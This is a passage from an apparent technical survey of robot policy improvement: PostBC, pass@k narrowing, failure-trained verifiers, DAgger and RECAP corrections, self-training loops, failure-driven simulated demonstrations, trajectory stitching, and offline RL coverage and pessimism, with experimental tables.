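But many tasks leave little room for random actions. Suppose a task has 100 steps and two possible actions at each, one of which ruins the attempt. If α is 2%, the policy takes the wrong action 1% of the time, and an otherwise perfect policy finishes only 0.99^100, or 37%, of its attempts. Keeping the success rate high requires much less noise, but then the policy hardly ever tries the actions it is missing.

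Wagenmaker and colleagues make this precise with a task that combines both problems. Half the time, the policy has to choose correctly at every step. The other half, it starts in one of several situations where the demonstrator uses two actions equally often. Some of these situations are rare, and one appears about once in the recordings, so the recordings can show only one of its two actions. If the policy's average reward must stay within ε of the demonstrator's, α can be at most 32ε, and the guaranteed γ at most 64ε/A.

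To match the guarantee for ordinary cloning, ε has to be about H²S log T / T. This shrinks as the number of recordings T grows, so the policy has to use less noise and takes longer to find an action that is still missing.

### Adding variety only where the data are thin

Posterior behavioural cloning, or PostBC, varies the amount of randomness with the amount of evidence. It treats the demonstrator's probabilities as unknown, assumes at first that every possible set of probabilities is equally likely, and updates on the recordings. The average of what remains plausible is called the posterior policy, and it has a simple formula:

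posterior probability of an action = (count of that action + 1) / (visits to the situation + A).

After 20 recorded presses of the first button and none of the other two, the posterior policy gives each unpressed button a probability of 1/23, or 4.3%. After 2,000 presses, that falls to 1/2,003, or 0.05%. The posterior policy therefore nearly matches the recorded frequencies where data are plentiful. It tries other actions more often where data are scarce, but this does little harm on average because the cloned policy may be wrong there anyway.

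PostBC uses the posterior policy with weight α and the ordinary cloned policy with weight 1 − α, where

α = 1 / max{A, H, log(HT)}.

In the button example, α is 1/3, so the mixed policy presses each unseen button 1.4% of the time. It would need about 70 attempts on average to find the rewarded one, whereas the cloned policy would never find it.

The main theorem assumes finite lists of situations and actions, the uniform starting belief described above, and a demonstrator whose choices depend only on the current situation and time step. It also uses a slightly smoother posterior when log(HT) is large compared with A. Under these assumptions, PostBC's average shortfall is still at most about H²S log T / T, the same as for ordinary cloning up to a constant factor. And with probability at least 1 − δ, every action in every situation has a probability of at least about

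1/(A + H + log(HT)) × min{demonstrator's probability / log(SH/δ), 1/(A + log(HT))}.

Ignoring logarithms, γ is therefore about 1/(A + H) for actions the demonstrator takes less than 1/A of the time. More common actions may need up to A(A + H) times as many samples as the demonstrator would. This guarantee barely weakens as the number of recordings grows, unlike the one for random noise.

Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better while keeping the same guarantee on average reward. Suppose a demonstrator making a single choice nearly always takes the one rewarded action, but may also take one unknown alternative with probability 1/(2T). T recordings will probably miss that alternative, so a policy that covers every possibility must give some probability to all A − 1 alternatives, and it loses reward equal to the total probability it gives them. If it splits a permitted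 loss of about (log T)/T evenly among them, each gets a probability of about (log T)/(TA). Dividing this by the demonstrator's 1/(2T) shows that γ can be at most about (log T)/A. PostBC comes close to this limit if the task has no more steps than actions.

These guarantees don't carry over directly to a robot arm, whose movements vary continuously and so have no finite A.

### How the method works on a robot

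A robot almost never sees the same camera image twice, so counting visits is useless. PostBC instead estimates how uncertain the demonstrator's action is, given the recordings. It builds several new datasets by drawing recordings at random from the original, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then trains a small network on each dataset to predict the demonstrator's action. The fewer similar recordings there are, the more the networks' predictions differ.

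The computer then trains the real policy, a diffusion model, on the original recordings with noise added to each action. The noise follows a bell curve whose spread matches the networks' disagreement in that situation. The policy learns to reproduce this wider range of actions and then runs like any other cloned policy. The method needs no rewards, but it does require training extra small networks, between 5 and 100 in the reported experiments.

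Adding noise can be justified exactly in a simple case. Suppose the demonstrator's action is a number drawn from a bell curve with known variance σ² and unknown mean, and the starting belief about the mean has variance 1. After T observations, the right noise to add has variance σ²/(σ² + T). If σ² is 1, this variance is 0.5 after one observation and 0.01 after 99.

But noise centred on recorded actions is more likely to produce nearby actions than distant ones, whereas the counting formula gives every unseen action the same chance. The noise can turn a grasp that lands slightly too far left into a range of grasps, some of which work, but it is much less likely to turn a grasp of the rim into a grasp of the handle.

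### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Wagenmaker and colleagues compared PostBC with ordinary cloning and with plain noise, which adds the same amount of noise to every training action. They tuned the amount of plain noise for each task and limited the number of demonstrations so that the base policies had room to improve. They ran the comparison in simulation, on three Robomimic tasks (lifting a cube, moving a can, and fitting a square nut on a peg) and 16 Libero kitchen tasks.

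In one set of experiments, the base policy made 1,000 or 2,000 practice attempts, and a second network learned from these attempts to estimate how promising each action was. The robot then sampled several actions at every step and took the one with the highest estimate. This is best-of-N applied to each step, with the second network as the verifier. The table gives average success rates after selection.

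| Tasks | Practice attempts | Ordinary cloning | Plain noise | PostBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1,000 | 59.4% | 61.5% | 74.2% |
| Lift | 2,000 | 68.1% | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Can | 1,000 | 70.3% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Can | 2,000 | 76.9% | 82.4% | 84.5% |
| Square | 1,000 | 44.8% | 48.1% | 52.4% |
| Square | 2,000 | 54.4% | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 1,000 | 33.1% | 43.1% | 55.1% |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 2,000 | 36.3% | 47.6% | 63.4% |

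The Libero results are the strongest evidence for PostBC, where it beat ordinary cloning by 22 and 27 percentage points. But plain noise produced more than 40% of that improvement, so a good part of it comes from any extra variety. On Can, plain noise did better than PostBC after 1,000 attempts and slightly worse after 2,000. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, as is PostBC's lead over plain noise on Square.

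Before selection, the three kinds of policy performed almost equally well. On Libero, ordinary cloning succeeded 22.2% of the time, plain noise 20.9% and PostBC 23.5%. As in the retry experiment, the base policies' success rates barely predicted how much each could improve.

On the Lift task, the researchers also used one policy for practice and another to supply the actions to choose from.

| Policy that practised | Policy that supplied the final choices | Success |
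|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | Ordinary cloning | 68.1% |
| Ordinary cloning | PostBC | 82.7% |
| PostBC | Ordinary cloning | 29.4% |
| PostBC | PostBC | 81.3% |

Success was above 80% whenever PostBC supplied the choices, whichever policy had collected the practice data. So PostBC's advantage here came from offering better actions to select, and its practice data gave no additional benefit. Success was surprisingly low, at 29.4%, when PostBC collected the practice data and ordinary cloning supplied the choices. Perhaps the second network, trained on PostBC's more varied actions, could not reliably rank the similar actions that ordinary cloning offered.

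PostBC also helped other methods of improving a policy. With DSRL, PostBC policies needed about half as many samples as ordinary cloning to reach 75% success on Lift and Can, and had a larger advantage on Square. On seven of the Libero tasks, DSRL made good progress from PostBC policies but little from the alternatives. DPPO, an RL method that changes the base policy's weights, reached 75% on Square with about half as many samples when it started from PostBC. Changing the weights can in principle produce actions outside the base policy's support, so this result suggests that the starting policy matters even when it doesn't strictly limit which actions training can reach.

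If PostBC works by compensating for limited data, its advantage should disappear as the number of demonstrations grows. This happened when the researchers varied the number of demonstrations for Square and improved each policy with DSRL. PostBC did much better than the two alternatives with few demonstrations, but all three performed equally well with 50.

On a real arm, they trained policies on just 10 demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, and gave each policy 100 practice attempts per task before best-of-N selection. Each figure is out of 20 trials:

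| Task | Cloning, before | Cloning, after | PostBC, before | PostBC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the corn in the pot | 3 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Pick up a banana | 2 | 10 | 4 | 16 |

If the two methods were equally good, a final gap as large as the corn's would appear about 2.5% of the time, and one as large as the banana's about 10% of the time. The final scores are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best-performing settings for each method. But the direction of the gaps agrees with the simulations.

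### Training for too long can also narrow a policy

More data removed the problem on Square, but a policy can lose coverage even with much larger datasets. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained policies on 200 demonstrations for each of five simulated tasks and measured pass@k throughout training, with all k attempts starting from the same position. The success rate on a single attempt often kept rising late in training, while pass@k for large k peaked earlier and then fell.

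Training can raise a policy's average success rate while lowering its pass@10, because it can improve the policy where it is already good and worsen it where it is weak. Suppose a policy succeeds 40% of the time from each of two starting positions. Its average is 40%, and its pass@10 is 99%. If further training changes those rates to 90% and 0%, the average rises to 45%, but pass@10 falls to 50%. An engineer who looked only at the average would choose the later version, which would produce no successful attempts to select from the second position.

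To find the cause, Sun and colleagues trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same task, then gave both the same new observations and the same noise. The policies' actions grew more alike at first, then diverged, which suggests that each policy was starting to memorise peculiarities of its own demonstrations. The narrowing also affected later improvement by RL. Between an earlier and a later version with similar success rates but different pass@k, RL improved the earlier one more.

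They also propose a way to choose when to stop training without running the robot. The method samples many actions for each situation in held-out demonstrations and measures how far each is from the demonstrator's. The smallest errors show whether good actions are still available, and the largest show how unreliable the policy is. On a real robot pushing a T-shaped block, this method selected the version after 46 passes through the data instead of the final one after 200. The earlier version's success rate was 10 percentage points higher on single attempts and 20 points higher on pass@5, but the test used only 20 starting positions, so the second gap is four positions.

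Sun and colleagues tested PostBC in the same simulations. It raised pass@10, as intended, but lowered the single-attempt success rate on some tasks, which had not happened in the original experiments. They think the added noise sometimes produces an action that doesn't suit what the robot sees. Their own method trains a generator to produce new observations and matching actions together, then trains the policy on an equal mix of real and generated examples. It achieved a higher pass@10 than PostBC and matched or exceeded ordinary cloning on single attempts.

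Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, found another way to get more variety from the same demonstrations. A single cloned policy tends to produce a narrow range of actions, but policies trained separately on the same data differ from one another. The researchers had several such policies practise, then used the pooled results to train the network that estimates each action's value. Performance after RL was 26% higher on average than when they pretrained that network on the demonstrations alone. The gain came from more varied practice data, which had not helped in the mixing experiment on Lift.

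### Borrowing actions from other situations

PostBC is meant to preserve what the demonstrator would do in the tasks the recordings cover. But a new task may need an action the demonstrator would never take in any similar-looking situation. *TMRL* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube from positions outside the training data. Neither ordinary cloning nor PostBC ever succeeded, even with the most attempts tested.

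Hong and colleagues instead add noise to what the policy sees and leave the recorded actions unchanged. During training, the amount of noise varies, and the policy receives the noise level as an input. With no noise, the policy does what the demonstrator did in that situation. As the noise increases, the policy can no longer distinguish similar situations, so it draws on actions from all of them. When the noise hides the situation completely, the policy might produce any action in the recordings. These actions are still whole, coherent movements, whereas they argue that adding noise to the actions tends to make a robot dither.

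A steering network then learns to choose how much blur to use at each moment, as well as the noise that DSRL already controls. On the cube task, this method reached nearly 100% success. DSRL stayed close to zero with an ordinary cloned policy, and starting from PostBC made little difference.

On a real arm, the base policy had to put a toy sausage in a pot, but almost always reached for a carrot. The steering network learned to blur the policy's inputs while the arm reached for the sausage, then sharpen them once the arm was holding something, because the policy could already put objects in the pot. On this and two other real-robot tasks, success rose to nearly 100% within an hour of practice per task, while DSRL without blur made almost no progress. The real-robot experiments did not include PostBC.

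The borrowed movements can also be dangerous in their new setting. Hong and colleagues warn that the method needs a safety filter, or a model that predicts an action's consequences, before anyone can rely on it.

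## What a robot's own failures and corrections add

Every test of a robot policy produces recordings of failures, which engineers can use in two ways. They can train a verifier on them so that the robot avoids the worst actions its policy proposes, but this does not change the base policy's support. They can also work out what the robot should have done after each mistake and train the policy on those recoveries, which widens the support by adding actions that the policy lacked in those situations.

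### Training a verifier on failed attempts

Demonstrations usually succeed, so they rarely show which actions are risky. In *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers*, Attarian, Vyse and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a simulated point that has to get past a wall through a wide gap or a narrow one. Half the demonstrations used each gap, and all of them succeeded. When small disturbances pushed the point during testing, a policy cloned from these demonstrations succeeded 59% of the time and failed mostly at the narrow gap. The researchers trained a small network to tell the policy's successful attempts from its failed ones, and used it to choose the best of 30 proposed actions at each step. The point then favoured the wide gap, and success rose to 90%.

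The full method works the same way on robots. Someone runs the policy and labels each attempt as a success or a failure. Each step of each attempt becomes a training example made up of the situation, the action and the time. One version of the verifier predicts whether the attempt succeeded. Another also predicts how soon. Its target is 0 for failed attempts and, in the simulated experiments, 0.99^n for a step n steps before success, which gives 0.90 at ten steps and 0.37 at a hundred. A sensible action sometimes gets a bad label because the robot made a mistake later, but it also appears in many successes, so on average it still scores higher than an action that causes failures.

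On a real two-armed robot, 60 labelled attempts per task were enough to train a useful verifier. Using it to choose the best of 10 proposals at each step raised success on five tasks by 25 to 80 percentage points, with an average of 49. The objects started within a limited range of positions, and each task had only 20 trials, but gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

The method fails if the policy always proposes nearly the same action, because the verifier then has nothing to choose from. Some of the simulated policies became almost deterministic with full training, so Attarian and colleagues stopped training them early and accepted a lower starting success rate. The verifier also has to learn from failures of the policy it will steer. When the researchers trained a verifier on a different policy's attempts at the same task, best-of-10 selection made little or no difference.

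They also tested π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, on 11 simulated tasks outside its fine-tuning data, and trained the verifier on 3,000 attempts per task. Best-of-10 selection raised average success from 25.5% to 56.3%. A second technique, classifier guidance, reached 75.3%. While the policy is generating an action, classifier guidance calculates which small change would raise the verifier's score and shifts the action in that direction. This can produce actions that the policy would never have proposed, so it isn't strictly selection. But some of the extra 19 points may come from good actions that the policy proposes too rarely to appear among ten samples.

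The verifier in these experiments learns once, from a fixed set of attempts. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), the robot acts with the current verifier, and its new successes and failures improve the verifier for the next round. The policy that proposes the actions stays the same, so more rounds can improve only the choice among the proposed actions.

### Why good demonstrations leave a policy lost after a mistake

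A cloned policy is trained on the situations its demonstrator got into, but when it runs, its own actions determine which situations come next. A small error can lead to an unfamiliar situation, where another error is more likely. Roboticists call this compounding error.

Suppose a policy chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations its demonstrator visits, and the task has T steps. The chance that it makes a mistake at some point is at most Tε. After that mistake, it may be wrong at all of the remaining steps, which number at most T. The average number of mistakes can therefore be as high as about T²ε. For a task with 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is an average of up to about 10 mistakes per attempt. If the policy were equally accurate wherever it went, the average would be 0.1.

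*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The computer runs the current policy and records the situations the policy reaches. An expert then gives the correct action for each one, including those no competent operator would have reached. The computer adds these examples to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process.

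With enough rounds, the learned policy's performance falls short of the expert's by at most about uTε, where T is the length of the task, ε is the error rate in the situations that the learned policies reach, and u is the most that a single wrong action can reduce performance if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the gap grows in proportion to the length of the task, not its square. If some mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound then grows with the square of the task length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during practice.

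Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps from a human expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about recovering from mistakes. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger did better because it put Mario next to the obstacles and recorded what the expert would do there.

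Robots have a similar problem when they miss a grasp. *FoRe* (Peng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that close the gripper on nothing and then carry it empty to the destination. The paper suggests that such a policy relies too much on the arm's position to track its progress through the task. In the demonstrations, a raised arm almost always means that the robot is holding the object.

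The remedy splits each demonstration into grasping and carrying, and trains a separate policy on each part. A third policy, for retries, starts as a copy of the grasping policy and is trained with RL in simulation, from scenes where the arm is already in a carrying position but the object is still on the table. The robot uses a force sensor to decide when to switch between the three policies. In simulated tasks with a suction gripper, success rose from 69.2% to 87.6% with one base model and from 85.9% to 92.4% with another. On a real robot, the gains were 25.0 and 21.7 points. The method changes several things at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the retry training. The retry policy needed no recorded recoveries, because the grasping skill was already in the data and RL adapted it to the situation after a miss.

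### Autonomous attempts and human corrections in RECAP

DAgger needs an expert to label every situation, which is awkward for a robot arm that takes dozens of actions a second. A more practical version lets the robot work by itself while a person watches and takes over when something goes wrong. *RaC* (2025) records the person's recoveries, which move the robot back to a position from which it had been succeeding, and corrections, which guide it through the part it got wrong. On three real two-armed tasks, this method worked better than both the same approach without deliberate recoveries and collecting more full demonstrations.

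The company Physical Intelligence combined corrections with the robot's own successes and failures in a method called RECAP. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it in *π*0.6* to train a policy that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. The policy first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots, then from demonstrations of the target task. The robot then attempted the task repeatedly. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator could take over to correct a mistake.

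A second network, the value function, learns from all these recordings to estimate how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. RECAP uses it to score every action by its advantage, which is how much better the next 50 steps went than the network predicted. Suppose the network predicts that a shirt will take another 300 steps. If 220 steps remain after the next 50, the robot is 30 steps ahead of the prediction, so the advantage is +30. If the robot drops the shirt and 400 steps remain instead, the advantage is −150. A single attempt can therefore contain both good and bad actions, whether or not it succeeds.

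The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with a short text label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and human corrections always count as positive. When the robot is running, its instructions include the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training. This technique is called advantage conditioning.

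Suppose the data for some situation contain 80 cases of a robot pulling a sleeve and 20 of it lifting the sleeve. If 8 of the pulls and 16 of the lifts are labeled positive, a policy that learned these frequencies exactly would lift 20% of the time without a label and 67% of the time with the positive label. If the data contained no lifts in that situation, the label could not make the policy lift the sleeve. Advantage conditioning is therefore a form of selection from the whole dataset, not just from the base policy. The robot's own attempts mostly show what the policy could already do, but the operator's corrections can add new behavior.

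Amin and colleagues measured three tasks over two rounds of collecting data and retraining:

| Task | Data collected in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 autonomous attempts | Success above 90% after one round; 50% more items per hour after two |
| Assemble boxes | 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections | Output per hour fell after one round, then reached twice the original rate |
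| Fold one T-shirt with its collar up | 600 autonomous attempts | 97% success |

On espresso and a more varied laundry task, adding the robot's own data more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The collar result shows how much selection can achieve without corrections. The starting policy often folded the shirt wrongly but sometimes got it right, which gave the method good attempts to reinforce. Box assembly used both the robot's own attempts and corrections, so its result doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

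The researchers say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot find solutions it would not have tried, while autonomous attempts improve details such as speed. They call the method's exploration "largely greedy" because it depends on randomness in the policy and on human help to find anything new.

A similar approach did not help in a smaller study. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained π0.5 to move a chess king between named squares in simulation. They added 1,000 of the policy's own attempts to 1,000 demonstrations, and in a larger test added 10,000 to 10,000. Neither training on the successes nor a version of advantage conditioning measurably improved on the demonstrations alone. The advantage label had some effect, with 30% success under the positive label and 24% under the negative one, but the model did only about as well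 as ordinary cloning.

Kripner and Straka also tried corrections from an automatic coach, which took over when a failure was imminent, and found no consistent gain. The coach may have added little because it used the same scripted expert that had produced the demonstrations. That expert already retried after missed grasps, so the policy had probably seen many recoveries. The study shows that the robot's own attempts don't automatically improve a policy, but it is not a full test of RECAP because it leaves out human corrections and the use of advantage labels in the initial training. It also covers only one task, with one training run per setting.

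### Keeping the successes and training again

The simplest way to learn from a robot's own attempts is to keep the successes, train the policy on them, and sample again. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) studies one round of this process, with best-of-N selection during the attempts. A vision-language model proposes a path for the gripper from the first camera image. At each decision, the policy generates several short movements, and the robot makes the one that stays closest to the path. The policy is then fine-tuned on the successful attempts.

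In simulation, selection alone raised average success on four tasks by 12.6 percentage points. Fine-tuning on 656 successful attempts raised it by 9.7 points without any selection at run time, so one round moved most of the benefit into the policy's weights. Most of the gain from fine-tuning came from stacking blocks, the hardest task, where success rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. The average gain on the other three was under 4 points. Zhang and Shah suggest that the policy's proposals vary more when it performs poorly, which leaves more room for selection to help.

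They also compared training on the robot's own successes with training on human demonstrations in four real tasks, using 20 to 100 recordings of either kind, and the results were similar. With 50 recordings of putting a carrot on a plate, the success rate was 70% with the robot's data and 65% with the human data, a difference of one success in 20 trials.

A round like this can bring new situations into the data even though every action comes from the existing policy. If a task has ten steps and half the policy's proposals at each step are good, a perfect verifier choosing from five proposals per step raises success from about 0.1% to 73%. The recordings then contain many examples of the later steps, which the policy almost never reached before. Training on them can make the policy more reliable at those steps, and the next round can start from the improved policy.

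But the same loop can narrow a policy. Suppose the robot makes 100 attempts from an easy starting position and 100 from a hard one, and succeeds 80 times from the first and 5 times from the second. Further training on these successes concentrates on what the robot already does well. If it never succeeds from the hard position, the new data contain no examples from there. Keeping the original demonstrations in the training set, or collecting more attempts from the hard position, reduces this imbalance.

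Experiments with repeated rounds have had mixed results. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) ran 20 rounds of 20 attempts each, keeping the expert demonstrations and every earlier success. The success rate rose at first and then levelled off. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes the narrowing of starting conditions as a known failure of self-training. To check for it, the paper draws the smallest convex boundary around all the starting states from which its policy succeeds. The area inside grew from 79.7 to 94.5 over three rounds. This is encouraging, but a few successes from unusual positions can enlarge the boundary without making the policy reliable throughout the area.

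Deliberate exploration can help a policy keep improving for more rounds. In *SOE* (2025), the robot tries structured variations on its usual actions. This was the only method tested that improved consistently on every simulated task over several rounds. *ReGuide* (2026) guides the policy during data collection so that the successful recordings include recoverable situations the robot would not normally reach.

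### Turning failures into new demonstrations

If a robot never recovers from a certain kind of failure, training it only on its own successes will not teach it to recover. *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses each failure to decide which new demonstrations to create in simulation. A vision-language model watches the video of a failed attempt and identifies what first went wrong and which features of the scene were involved. The system then rebuilds the scene in a simulator and varies those features, for example by moving a bowl or turning a drawer.

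The corrective actions come from real recordings of successes elsewhere. A program cuts these recordings into segments, shifts each segment to fit the objects' new positions, runs the result in the simulator, and keeps the runs that succeed. The policy trains on these runs and the original real demonstrations, then practises in the same simulated scenes with RL.

The researchers tested four real tasks under conditions that had caused failures and that the original data did not cover, with 20 trials per task:

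| Training | Average success under failure conditions |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 26.25% |
| RL in the rebuilt scenes, without the new demonstrations | 32.5% |
| An hour of new real demonstrations of the failure cases | 71.25% |
| New simulated demonstrations, without RL | 83.75% |
| New simulated demonstrations, then RL | 90% |

RL by itself added only about 6 points, even though it ran in the rebuilt scenes and kept training on the original demonstrations. Yu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the original policy rarely finding a successful action in those scenes, which left little for the rewards to reinforce. The new demonstrations supplied successful actions and accounted for most of the improvement. For example, when the drawer faced a different way than in the recordings, the original policy failed all 20 trials, while the fully trained one succeeded in 17.

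The simulated demonstrations also did better than the real ones, but the comparison matched the two by preparation time, and the simulator could produce many more demonstrations in that time. Simulation worked better when it concentrated on the observed failures. A version that varied the scenes broadly, without using the diagnosis of those failures, reached 77.5%.

Besides simulation, corrections can come from models adapted from human videos. *Learning from Failure* (2026) uses such models to work out better actions for the situations in which a robot failed. It then trains the policy on these corrections and the robot's successes together, with advantage conditioning as in RECAP.

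F4R also kept improving over several rounds, because each new policy failed in different ways and so provided new failures to rebuild. Success at stacking bowls rose from 30% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%, although the last gain is one trial out of 20. Success at picking fruit rose from 40% to 100% in the first round, so there was nothing left to fix in the next two.

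## Building new routes from pieces of recorded play

Suppose one recording shows a robot walking through a maze from A to B and then into a dead end, while another shows it walking from B to C. No recording goes from A to C, but a policy could get there by following the first recording to B and then switching to the second. RL researchers call this stitching, which means joining parts of different recorded trajectories into a route that no recording contains. Unlike the corrections in the previous section, stitching requires no new recordings.

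A value function can make the switch at B reliable. As with one of the verifiers in the previous section, the value of a place can be 0.99^n, where n is the number of steps left to C. If the second recording takes 10 steps from B to C, B gets a value of 0.90. The learner passes this value back along the first recording, multiplying by 0.99 for each step. If A is 10 steps before B, it gets a value of 0.99^20, or 0.82, although no recording that started there reached C. The dead end keeps a value of zero. A policy that always moves towards higher values will therefore go from A to B and then turn towards C. This method, which builds each estimate from the estimate for the next step, is called temporal difference (TD) learning.

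A cloned policy can also stitch by luck. If its only input is the robot's current position, then at B it will follow each recording about half the time, so about half its walks from A will reach C. With ten such junctions in a row, only about one walk in 1,024 succeeds. The policy still gives the new route some probability, and the value function selects it.

A policy that uses its whole history to choose actions may never make the turn, because no recorded walk from A did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a weakness of Decision Transformer, a model that learns to continue recorded sequences. *QHyer* (2026) illustrates it with a maze in which the data for different regions came from different policies. Decision Transformer went towards the wrong corner, while IQL, which learns values, reached the goal. In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025), models that learned only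 by imitation never scored higher than the best recording in their data, but a version that also learned values did.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) explains that, in scheduling problems, stitching matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 20 decisions with two options each, and the recorded choices were made at random. About one recording in a million contains the right option for every decision. But 20 recordings together will almost certainly contain the right option for each decision at least once, provided earlier choices don't change which decisions come later.

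### Choosing at every step

Suppose a task has three steps, and a policy takes the right action with probability 0.1 at each. A whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, so the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts is about 6%. If a reliable verifier instead chooses among 20 proposed actions at each step, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The chance of completing all three steps is then 0.88^3, or about 68%. This takes 60 proposed actions, whereas 60 whole attempts take 180.

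The advantage grows quickly with the length of the task. If a task has H steps and the right action has probability p at each, the average wait for a successful whole attempt is 1/p^H attempts. To keep the total risk of failure below δ when choosing at every step, it is enough to draw about

ln(H/δ) / p

proposals per step. With 50 steps, p = 0.1 and a 5% risk, that is 69 proposals per step, or about 3,500 in all. The average wait for a successful whole attempt would be 10^50 attempts.

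But choosing at every step requires a much better verifier. It has to recognise a good action immediately, even if the consequences appear hundreds of steps later, whereas a verifier for whole attempts only has to recognise success at the end. If the verifier in the three-step example picks a right action only 80% of the time when one is available, the success rate falls from 68% to 35%. A value function can serve as the verifier, but the data limit its accuracy.

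### What a fixed dataset has to cover

Offline RL means learning from a fixed dataset that includes rewards. The learner cannot try an action to find out what happens, so it depends entirely on what the recordings cover.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, distinguish two conditions. All-policy coverage requires the data to cover every policy the learner might consider. Single-policy coverage requires them to cover only one good policy, and a suitably cautious learner will then do at least as well as that policy, apart from errors due to limited data. One common way to measure single-policy coverage is the largest value, over all situations and actions, of the ratio

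how often the good policy reaches the situation and takes the action / how often the data show it.

Suppose the good policy spends 5% of its steps on an action that makes up only 0.05% of the data. The ratio is 100, so the data must contain about 100 times as many steps as the good policy's own recordings to include that action equally often. If the action never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite. In this form, the condition applies to single steps rather than whole routes, so the maze data cover the route from A to C even though no recording follows it.

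If the data leave out an action, no method can work out its value from the data alone. Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors, and every recording uses the first, which earns a reward of 0.5. The second door earns 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. As in the earlier example with three buttons, the recordings are the same in both worlds, so the robot picks the second door with the same probability q in each. Compared with always choosing the better door, it loses 0.5 × (1 − q) on average in the first world and 0.5 × q in the second. These losses add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more.

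### Pessimism about untried actions

A neural network gives some value to every action, including those it has never seen, and a policy that picks the action with the highest value tends to pick one the network greatly overestimates. Suppose 20 untried actions are all worthless, and the network's estimates of their values have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the 20 estimates will be 0.56 on average, more than the 0.5 that the first door really earns. A robot that could practise would try the action and discover the error, but an offline learner never tries it. TD learning then passes the error back to the values of earlier steps.

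The standard remedy is pessimism, assuming that an action is poor until there is enough data to show otherwise. One version subtracts a penalty from an action's average reward that shrinks with the number of recorded tries n, such as 1/√n. An action that averaged 0.5 over 400 tries then scores 0.45, while one that averaged 0.8 over only 4 tries scores 0.3, so the learner prefers the first. If the second still averaged 0.8 after 100 tries, it would score 0.7 and the learner would switch to it. An action with no tries gets the lowest possible value.

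A pessimistic learner in the door example always picks the first door. It does as well as the best policy that the recordings cover, but it misses the better door in the world where one exists. Pessimism lets a learner use partial data safely, but it doesn't fill the gaps in that data.

Other methods are pessimistic in less direct ways. ReBRAC penalises a policy for moving away from the recorded actions, and IQL learns values using only actions in the data. For language models, Cao and colleagues study training that compares each output's reward with a baseline score. They prove that shifting this baseline by a constant can act as pessimism. With this shift, their guarantee requires only single-policy coverage.

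### Recordings without a task

Good coverage is easier to get if the person or program being recorded has no particular task. Training robots on such play data goes back to *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019), by Lynch and colleagues, in which people operated a simulated robot without an assigned task. In 2022, Yarats and colleagues released the ExORL datasets, which agents had collected by exploring without a task reward, and found that with data this varied, ordinary RL algorithms could match or beat those designed for offline learning.

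*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of tests for learning from recordings of this kind. Its play data come from scripts, not people. In the cube tasks, a script makes a simulated arm repeatedly pick up a random block and put it in a random place or on another block. In the scene tasks, the arm operates a drawer, a window, a cube and two buttons that lock or unlock the drawer and window. In the puzzle tasks, the arm presses random buttons on a board where each press changes the colour of that button and its neighbours. The maze recordings come from a trained walking policy that heads for one random goal after another.

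The scripts also add noise to the arm's movements. When Park and colleagues removed the noise from one dataset for moving a single cube, success fell from 99% to 6%. Without noise, the recordings contain almost no examples of what to do after a slightly wrong movement. Park and colleagues suggest that people collecting data for offline learning may need to prioritize coverage well above skill.

Coverage alone is not enough either. In another set of maze recordings, a four-legged robot changed direction at random every 10 steps, with a lot of noise. The best of six methods reached the goal 37% of the time in the medium maze and 10% in the large one. With the recordings of walks towards goals, the best results were 96% and 91%.

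### Steering a policy cloned from play

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested DSRL, their noise-steering method, on ten OGBench tasks using only recorded data. They trained a flow policy to imitate the recordings, estimated action values from the same recordings, and used these estimates to train the steering network. The frozen policy mostly produces actions like the recorded ones, so the method needs no separate penalty for untried actions.

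| Task | Cloned flow policy | With noise steering | Best of nine other offline RL methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one cube | 3% | 93% | 97% |
| Move two cubes | 0% | 53% | 36% |
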